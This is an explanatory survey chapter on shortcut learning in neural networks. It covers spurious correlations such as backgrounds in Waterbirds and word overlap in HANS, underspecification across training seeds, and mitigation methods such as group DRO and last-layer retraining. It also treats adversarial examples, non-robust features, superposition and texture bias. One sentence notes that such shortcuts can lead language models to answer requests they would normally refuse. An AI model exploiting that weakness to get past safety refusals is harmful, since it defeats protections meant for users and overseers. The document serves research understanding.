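An ordinary ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, learned to classify every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on its worst group, waterbirds on land. The 56 images in this group make up 1.2% of the training set, so in a test set with the same proportions, misclassifying 40% of them would lower average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

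The network classified every training example correctly, including the exceptions. It had apparently memorised many of them, as the linear model did using private features, and relied on the background for new birds. The gap between training and test error was small on average but 40 points for the worst group, so a shortcut can show up in this gap if researchers measure the exceptions separately.

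### Word overlap

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were just checking whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. This rule works when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but it fails if the first is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

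The usual training set, MNLI, gave models little reason to learn anything better. Of its 392,702 sentence pairs, 2,419 have a second sentence that uses only words from the first, and in 89% of those the first sentence implies the second. About half of the exceptions have "not" or a similar word in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them with another shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer half the time. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model at the time, and tested each on HANS. All four were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they scored below 10% in most cases, though guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer"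 and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

The sentences were harder than those in MNLI, but that doesn't explain the pattern, because crowdworkers scored 76% and did about equally well on both halves of the test. Three linguists averaged 97%. BERT probably could tell subjects from objects, since other researchers had found that it handled subject-verb agreement well, but training on MNLI hadn't taught it how that distinction affects whether one sentence implies another.

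### Shortcuts in current models

These older cases involved networks that were small by today's standards, but more recent tests still find shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns from real questions about images and tested 15 large vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Even the best models frequently relied on such patterns.

Language models also learn shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that they associate sentence structures with subject areas, and do worse when a familiar structure appears in a different area. The same weakness can lead a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 are speculative because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on the data in question. The study also left out reasoning models. According to *Evaluating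 Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), de Leeuw and colleagues found that language models doing arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols relied on the symbols' learned associations.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes a test of whether models still answer correctly when all the nouns or all the verbs are deleted. The table gives accuracy on the intact sentences and the share of above-chance performance that remains without nouns. ANLI is a harder inference dataset that people wrote to fool earlier models.

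| Model | MNLI accuracy | Kept without nouns | ANLI accuracy | Kept without nouns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa (2019), trained for the task | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Guessing among three answers gives about 33%, so Qwen's 63% corresponds to about 68% accuracy on MNLI without nouns. Some of this accuracy may not come from shortcuts, because the remaining words sometimes settle the answer legitimately, and a model may have memorised examples from a dataset that has been public for years. But all the models keep less of their performance on ANLI, as one would expect if MNLI contains more surface cues.

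There is less direct evidence that particular shortcuts have disappeared. BERT learned its word-overlap rule from training on MNLI, whereas the newer models in this comparison answer without special training for the task. On MNLI, they also keep less of their performance than RoBERTa does when either nouns or verbs are missing. However, *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models still tend to do better on inferences about metaphors when the two sentences share more words. This is only a correlation, and sentence pairs with little overlap may be harder.

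Newer designs aren't necessarily less prone to shortcuts. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted shortcuts in images for *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* and found that vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, almost entirely ignored the real features. Older convolutional networks resisted the shortcuts somewhat better at low learning rates.

### Equal test scores, different rules

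When a shortcut predicts the labels better than the core feature does, minimising error favours the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They describe a second kind of failure, underspecification, in which many different rules do equally well on ordinary test data and training returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. In the cow example, grass predicted 95% of the labels and shape 93%, so retraining would usually produce a network that relies on grass. If both predicted 95%, one run might produce a network that relies on grass and the next a network that relies on shape.

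This suggests the simple check of training the same network several times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines its starting weights and the order of the examples). D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet this way. They also took one larger network, BiT, which had already been trained on about 300 million images, and adapted it to ImageNet 30 times. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

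| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Runs that were almost indistinguishable on ordinary images differed much more on the pixelated ones. A run's ordinary test score was at most weakly related to its accuracy on the corrupted images, so choosing the run with the best score wouldn't have helped. Two ResNet-50s gave different answers for 16% of ordinary test images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

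Ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. The predicted probabilities of two versions fitted the true rates of disease equally well for the four cameras used in training, but not for the new one.

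The clearest example involves word overlap. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of its last layer and the order of the examples. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI questions, but their scores on sentence pairs that swapped subject and object ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The 0% in the original HANS study was therefore one result from a wide range, and another training run might have scored much higher.

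The versions also fall into two fairly distinct types, those that use sentence structure and those that rely on word overlap. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two types lie in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. Small changes to the weights would therefore probably not turn one type into the other.

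### Refitting only the last layer

A network that gives the wrong answer may still have extracted the right feature, as in Tsoy and Konstantinov's layer swaps. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network in the ordinary way, froze every layer except the last, and replaced the last layer with a new one fitted on a small held-out set in which every group was equally common.

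The cow example shows why this can work. Suppose the earlier layers compute two features, each +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". Shape is right 93% of the time and background 95%, and their errors are independent. The best last layer adds them with weights equal to the log-odds that each is right:

$$\ln\frac{0.93}{0.07} = 2.6 \quad \text{for shape}, \qquad \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.9 \quad \text{for background}$$

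When shape and background disagree, the network follows the background, so it gets every cow on sand wrong. In a balanced set, the background predicts the label correctly half the time, so its best weight is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. The refitted network uses shape alone and gets 93% of every group right, but its accuracy on new photographs from the original source falls from 95% to 93%.

Real datasets show the same pattern. As shortcuts, a model can use gender to predict hair colour in celebrity faces (second row), words like "never" to predict contradiction in MNLI, and mentions of certain social groups to predict toxicity in CivilComments.

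| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, last layer refitted | Average, ordinary training | Average, last layer refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Celebrity faces | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. It scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%. The first network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but the original backgrounds had more influence on its predictions.

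These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the core feature there. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a more complicated picture. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a network with a refitted last layer could predict the label from the complicated picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched the label, refitting sometimes still worked, but it failed when the pictures were photographs of cars and trucks.

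The results show that a network can rely on a shortcut and still have learned other features. This is consistent with the findings of Shah and colleagues, who measured networks' answers when the simple feature was perfectly predictive. If a shortcut has no exceptions and is much more available than the core feature, the network can still learn little of the core feature. Refitting also requires knowing what the shortcut is and collecting examples where it fails.

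### Weighting the worst group

Another approach changes what training minimises. Sagawa and colleagues use a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the highest average loss of any group instead of the average over all examples. It gives each group $g$ a weight $q_g$. At each step, the method takes an example with loss $\ell$ from one group and makes two updates:

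$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta \ell}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \alpha\, q_g \nabla \ell(w)$$

Between the two, it rescales the group weights so that they sum to 1. Groups with high losses gain weight, so their examples then change the network's parameters more. Suppose four groups each start with a weight of 0.25, and three have a loss of 0.1 while the fourth has a loss of 2. With $\eta = 0.5$, one update for each group raises the fourth group's weight to 0.46.

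Group DRO does little if the network can fit every training example, because then no group has a high training loss. With standard settings, it scored 41.1% on the worst group of celebrity faces, the same as ordinary training. It needs a way to prevent an exact fit, such as a very strong penalty on large weights or early stopping.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
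| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training much worse on this group. A network that can't fit all its training examples fails on the rare exceptions first, since they contribute least to the average loss.

Two simpler methods are to give examples from rare groups more weight, or to remove examples from common groups until all groups are the same size. The earlier model with a faint core feature, a strong shortcut and 100 private features shows how the two differ. The shortcut was right for 95 training examples and wrong for five. Giving those five 19 times the weight leaves the smallest-norm solution unchanged, because it already fits every example. If we instead keep only five of the 95, the shortcut is right half of the time and its contribution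 falls to zero. The core feature then contributes 0.09 to each margin, and the model classifies every new example correctly.

*The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), cites a similar result for large models, in which removing common examples gave a lower worst-group error than weighting rare ones more heavily. It also cites LaBonte and colleagues, who found that weighting can lower worst-group accuracy later in training. However, removing data leaves the model less to learn from.

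Kirichenko and colleagues collected results for the main methods of training away shortcuts. One of these, "train twice", trains a network, finds the examples that network gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second network.

| Method | Examples that need group labels | Waterbirds | Celebrity faces | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
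| Train twice | Held-out set | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Equal-sized groups | All | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | All | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last layer refitted | Held-out set | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

These are worst-group accuracies. All the methods beat ordinary training, but the margin depends on how well ordinary training is tuned. It scored 60.0% on Waterbirds in one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and 74.9% here. The other methods all use group labels, if only to choose their settings, so none of them removes a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

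### Looking for what stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with their cow example, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every data source. Researchers need to know which source each example came from, but they don't need to know the shortcut. If grass predicts cows correctly 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, the best weight for grass is 1.4 in the first and 2.2 in the second. If shape is right 93% of the time in both countries, its best weight is 2.6 in both.

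In practice, the method adds a penalty to the training error $\hat{R}_e$ of each source $e$. Imagine multiplying all of the network's outputs $f$ by a number $s$. If the outputs already suit a source, changing $s$ slightly away from 1 won't lower the error there. The method therefore minimises

$$\sum_e \left[\hat{R}_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{ds}\hat{R}_e(s f)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that relied on grass would be overconfident in one country or underconfident in the other, so it would pay the penalty.

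This method can fail in several ways. If grass predicts cows 90% of the time in both countries, it passes the test just as a core feature would. If one country's photographs are blurrier, so that shape is right only 85% of the time there, the best weight for shape differs between the countries (2.6 and 1.7), and the penalty discourages the use of shape even though it is a core feature.

Large networks cause a further problem because they can fit the training data exactly, which makes the penalty almost zero. With cross-entropy and a margin of 10 on every training example, the slope in the formula is about −0.0005 and its square is about 0.0000002. The penalty is this small whether the network got its margins from shape, from grass or by memorising each photograph.

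In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods for learning from several sources, including this one, and found that none clearly beat carefully tuned ordinary training. Two later studies of features, both cited by Kirichenko and colleagues, help explain why. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained network did well in a new setting once its last layer was fitted to data from that setting. Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary training produced features about as good as those from specialised methods such as group DRO.

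### Changing the data

If people know the shortcut and can alter it without changing the correct label, they can add training examples that contradict it. McCoy and colleagues enlarged MNLI by about 8% by adding 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. The MNLI accuracy of a simpler model that ignores word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0%, because it could not represent the better rule.

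The improvement carried over to some, but not all, of the kinds of sentence that the researchers had left out of the added data. When they left out passive sentences that imply the second sentence but kept those that don't, BERT scored 0% on the kind they had left out. It had apparently learned a new shortcut from the added data, that a passive sentence never implies the second one.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* reports that further training on synthetic examples made vision-language models better at handling misleading patterns they had not seen, but lowered their overall performance. If a cue is usually right, a model that stops using it will do worse on ordinary questions, as the refitted cow classifier did.

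### Broad pretraining

Pretraining on a large and varied dataset requires no knowledge of the shortcut, though the data and computing power cost money. BiT, a network pretrained this way, scored about twice as high as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet (52.0% against 25.9%) and nearly three times as high on pixelated images. BiT was also a larger network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data.

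BiT was still underspecified. Between runs, its accuracy varied about five times as much on ObjectNet as on the matching ImageNet classes, and two runs disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images. BERT was also pretrained on a large amount of text, but many of its 100 versions still learned to rely on word overlap when trained on MNLI. Pretraining can give a network better features, but the later training data still influence which of them it uses.

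## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

People can see the shortcuts described so far, such as the water behind a bird or a chest tube in an X-ray, but networks also use patterns that people cannot see. Researchers came across these patterns through adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to change a classifier's answer. In the best-known case, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The two photographs look the same to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) also describes alterations that people can see but would ignore. Stickers on a stop sign made a network classify it as a yield sign, and a pair of printed glasses made a face-recognition network identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

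An attacker usually finds the alteration by projected gradient descent, adjusting the pixels while the network's weights stay fixed. Each step lowers the loss for the class the attacker wants. If a step takes the image further than some distance $\varepsilon$ from the original, the attacker pulls it back to that distance.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up over many pixels. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each one equals $0.02y$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. A single pixel's sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The sum of all the pixels has a mean of $200y$ and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.04 against the label, which is a twenty-fifth of the noise's standard deviation, the sum's mean becomes $-200y$ and its sign is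 right only 2.3% of the time.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues extend the usefulness score from the cow example, the average of label times feature. They scale each feature $f$ to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and define its robust usefulness as what remains of the score when an attacker makes the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} y f(x + \delta)\Big]$$

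A useful, non-robust feature has positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness. The sum of 10,000 pixels, for example, has a usefulness of 0.89 and a robust usefulness of −0.89. A patch whose average brightness is always exactly $y$ has a usefulness of 1 and a robust usefulness of 0.96, because the same attack can move that average by only 0.04. Ordinary training does not take robust usefulness into account.

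The definition is too broad to establish whether invisible patterns carry information of their own. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that a feature can meet it in two ways. The feature can combine many faint signals, as the pixel sum does, or it can mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that carries no information about the label. An attacker can flip the mixture through its fragile part, but all of its usefulness comes from the robust part.

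### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested this directly in their main experiment. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, chose a target class for each training photograph, and altered the photograph until the network assigned it to that class. The change to each photograph had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, which is about 0.009 per number on a scale from 0 to 1 if spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image. They relabelled each altered photograph as its target class, so the whole training set looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They did the same with ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

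| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Animal photographs test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, targets from a fixed permutation | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The permuted case has lower scores but is the stronger evidence. The target is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and the visible animal predicts the training label perfectly. A network that learned to go by the visible animal would call every cat in the test set a deer and get every test photograph wrong. The trained network scored 43.7%, so it must have used something in the alterations that also occurs in ordinary photographs of the target classes. Only 16.2% of its answers on the test set matched the permuted label for the visible animal.

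Ilyas and colleagues repeated the permuted case, altering the images to fool a network that they had trained to resist such attacks. A new network trained on these images scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the permuted ones, so it had learned from the visible animals. The patterns in the original experiment were also predictive on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with somewhat different photographs, where the networks trained on random and permuted targets scored 55% and 44%.

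In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the two matched in the attack-resistant network's last layer of features. They gave the result the original's label, so features that this network ignored should have no relation to the labels. As a control, they built another set in the same way using an ordinary network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs with attacks of two sizes.

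| Training | No attack | $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, "robustified" set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Against attacks, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training on the robustified set produced a partly resistant network, so the data must account for some of the fragility. But the resistance was limited. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a stronger collection of attacks, with a limit on the change to each pixel, to test networks trained on such sets. In one comparison, accuracy was 14.4% under projected gradient descent and 12.4% under the stronger attacks.

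### Leaks, copies and bugs

The random-target result could also arise because the attack shifts a feature slightly toward the new label. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, the product of the new label and the feature averages 0 before the attack and 0.1 after it. A network that learns this weak correlation will classify ordinary cats and dogs correctly. If the two labels are swapped instead, the average is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it, so a network that learns the feature will misclassify ordinary cats and dogs.

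Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten features that provably withstand small changes. A linear classifier restricted to these features scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set, so visible features explain at least part of the 63.3%. After training on the permuted set, it scored 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in the permuted case.

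The alterations may not be necessary. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, labelled the training photographs with its answers, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, wrongly labelled photographs scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace regards both experiments as distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its answers. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that copying helps only if the copied features are useful. A network that links green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn that link from the error. Their reply seems right, because distillation describes only how the information reached the new network, and that information must also hold for ordinary photographs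 to improve the test score.

The most important qualification is that some adversarial examples carry no useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made such examples by altering a photograph so that one network assigns it to the target class while ten other networks still classify it correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the permuted experiment with both kinds of adversarial example.

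| Attack | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on permuted labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new attack fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, but a second network learned nothing about ordinary photographs from its alterations. Even with the standard attack, the network in this version followed the visible objects more often than the alterations. Nakkiran limited the change to each pixel, whereas Ilyas and colleagues limited the total length of the change. When Nakkiran limited the total length instead, the two accuracies were 33.2% and 27.3%. How much a network relies on the invisible features over the visible ones therefore depends on how the attack was set up.

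Fitting noise can also make a network fragile. Nakkiran trained a network to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule for this task withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel. After the network had fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Overfitting caused the fragility here, because the network had to bend its decision boundary sharply to fit the wrong labels.

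Engstrom and colleagues accept these results but say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so removing errors from the models won't remove the problem. They add that Nakkiran's examples don't fool other networks or teach them anything. Ilyas and colleagues had found a similar link across five kinds of network. The networks that learned most from one network's adversarial examples were also fooled most often by those examples. If two networks learn the same fragile feature, an attack on that feature will work on both.

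Li and colleagues question how useful non-robust features are outside supervised training. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original photographs. Across these methods and ordinary supervised training, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks transferred well between different kinds of network trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

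They conclude that non-robust features are not "real" features but shortcuts specific to one way of training. The results show only that these features have low availability under other training methods, not that they have low predictivity. Training without labels does not reward a network for extracting a faint pattern just because it predicts a label.

### More features than dimensions

These experiments concern what the data contain. A different line of work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 20 units can hold 20 features in perpendicular directions, each of which later layers can read without disturbance from the others. It can hold more if the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the value that the network reads for feature $j$ is

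$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum, called interference, stays small on ordinary inputs if only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features together.

When 100 feature directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps between any one direction and all 100, including itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. An attacker who can change the list of feature strengths by a total length $\varepsilon$ can therefore move the reading of one feature by up to $\sqrt{5}\,\varepsilon$, or about $2.2\varepsilon$, compared with at most $\varepsilon$ if the directions did not overlap. Four fifths of that maximum movement comes through the other 99 features, which may be unrelated to the target. This would explain why adversarial patterns look like noise.

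Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features active less often, the models represented more of them and became easier to attack. Training the models against attacks reduced the number of features they represented. Vulnerability also depended on how the features were arranged, and dipped when they lay in opposite pairs.

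Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition in a full-sized image network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making such a network more robust changes its superposition, not the reverse. They measured superposition indirectly in versions of ResNet-18 trained against attacks of different strengths, using sparse autoencoders, which separate a layer's activations into features. The activations of the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct, which suggests less superposition. In the last of four stages, a strong attack raised the number of active features from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows how much of the fragility of real networks comes from superposition.

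Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show that superposition is enough to cause fragility, at least in a small artificial task. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between features, and gradient descent found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical). When they gave each class its own dimension, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. The theory also suggests why attacks transfer between models. When the classes varied independently in the data, separately trained models arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when correlations in the data made every model arrange them in nearly the same way.

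They then trained vision transformers on photographs and squeezed the last layer's input into a few dimensions. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack affected the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to squeezing, raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. These correlations measure how well the overlaps predict the pattern of an attack's effects, not how easily the attack succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary.

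The two accounts are compatible, because one is about which patterns predict the label and the other is about how a network stores them. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect them using the toy model of Gorton and Lewis. Of the model's 100 features, 30 represented robust features and had an amplitude of 6.0, while the other 70 represented non-robust features and had an amplitude of 0.2. Models trained against attacks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested. Ordinary training dropped no features at two of those levels.

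The result is clean partly because of how Elimadi set up the task. The model reconstructs its input without labels, so "non-robust" only means faint. With these settings, the attacks had a length of roughly 1, a tenth of the average input's length and several times the largest value a faint feature can take. Leaving out a strong feature also adds about 900 times as much squared error as leaving out a faint one. Under these conditions, a model gains little from keeping the faint features. No one has shown that networks trained on photographs drop their non-robust features as cleanly.

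### Training against attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training example with the worst version of it that an attacker could make:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon} \ell(h_w(x + \delta),\, y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, people choose which changes to an image the network should ignore, and they choose changes that make no difference to them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way of imposing a human notion of similarity on the network. The network is trained to give the same answer for two photographs that look the same to people, even if a predictive pattern distinguishes them.

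They work this out for two classes with normal distributions, using an approximation that becomes exact in high dimensions. An ordinary classifier weights each direction by the distance between the class means divided by the variance, so it relies heavily on directions where the data hardly vary. Adversarial training replaces the true variance $s$ with

$$\frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}}$$

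where $\lambda$ is smaller for stronger attacks. With $\lambda = 10$, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, which reduces the weight on that direction by 16%. A variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137, which reduces the weight by 93%. The classifier mostly gives up the directions in which a tiny change would have meant a lot.

Those directions were useful, so a network loses accuracy when it stops using them. In the CIFAR-10 results above, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.3% to 90.8%, and raised accuracy under the larger attack from zero to 70.9%. Adversarial training is also slow, because with the seven attack steps that Ilyas and colleagues used, each update needs about eight gradient calculations instead of one. These results are from 2019, but in 2025 Gorton and Lewis still described adversarial training as the dominant defence, and listed its heavy computation and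 lower accuracy on unaltered images as problems.

The loss of accuracy isn't inevitable on every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which one rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds a fragile one. Protection is also limited to the changes people thought to include in training. A network trained to tolerate faint changes to every pixel has not been trained against stickers or printed glasses.

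### Do the same changes sway people?

At least some alterations that fool networks also seem to affect human vision before a person has had time to look properly. Buckner describes an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered photographs in ways that could mislead people who had only limited time to look. People often mistook the cat in one altered photograph for a dog.

Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that computers had misclassified, many of which looked like meaningless patterns, and asked them to guess, with no time limit, which label a computer would choose. People guessed correctly more often than chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks capture what things look like to people but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is.

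The results show that people may be able to partly understand an error that looks bizarre at first. Neither experiment shows that people use the faint patterns in CIFAR-10, because guessing a machine's answer is a different task from naming an object, and the meaningless images were plainly visible.

### Error, artefact or knowledge

People might still dismiss a pattern they can't see, however well it predicts. Buckner connects this to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Until that date, every green emerald is also grue, yet people expect later emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people's sense of similarity to pick out properties that helped their ancestors. But Quine's answer doesn't show that other properties are useless for prediction. A network, which has a different inductive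 bias, may pick out some that people miss.

Buckner considers three things such a pattern could be. The first is noise, in which case a network that uses it is making an error. Nakkiran's examples fit this description, but the permuted-label experiment shows that not all such patterns are noise.

A predictive pattern that people cannot see could be an artefact, which predicts something real but comes from the way an instrument or method processes the scene. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light is coming from, though there is no flare in the scene. Buckner suggests checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, since an artefact of one method should disappear under another. The evidence so far is mixed. Different kinds of network find the same patterns when trained with labels, but Li and colleagues found that the patterns lose most of their usefulness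 for networks trained without labels. The good scores on CIFAR-10.1 don't rule out artefacts either, because a trace left by cameras or by shrinking the images could appear in both test sets.

The last possibility is that the pattern is real but people cannot perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to people. Buckner speculates that networks which predict how proteins fold may likewise depend on patterns of interaction across the whole molecule that are too complex for people to grasp.

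Another of Buckner's tests is to intervene on the pattern and see what else changes. Altering the faint pattern in a photograph of a cat changes the network's answer, but the animal is still a cat. The pattern is therefore at most a sign of the category and plays no part in making the animal a cat. That doesn't make it an artefact, since many reliable signs are not causes, and Buckner allows that requiring a cause may be too strict. The test could give a clearer answer for proteins. If chemists used such a pattern to choose a change to a protein, and the protein then folded as predicted, they would have good evidence that the pattern was real, whether or not anyone could see it.

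## Texture, shape and the errors people and networks make

People can see both an animal's outline and the texture of its coat, but a network may weigh the two cues differently than people do. In an ordinary photograph both cues point to the same answer, so the answer doesn't show which one the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues therefore made images in which the cues disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018).

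### The cue-conflict test

Researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another but keeps the first image's contours. They combined objects and textures from 16 categories to make 1,280 images. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions mentioned neither shape nor texture. Four convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, classified the same pictures. All four had correctly classified every original object and texture image used to make these pictures.

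The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
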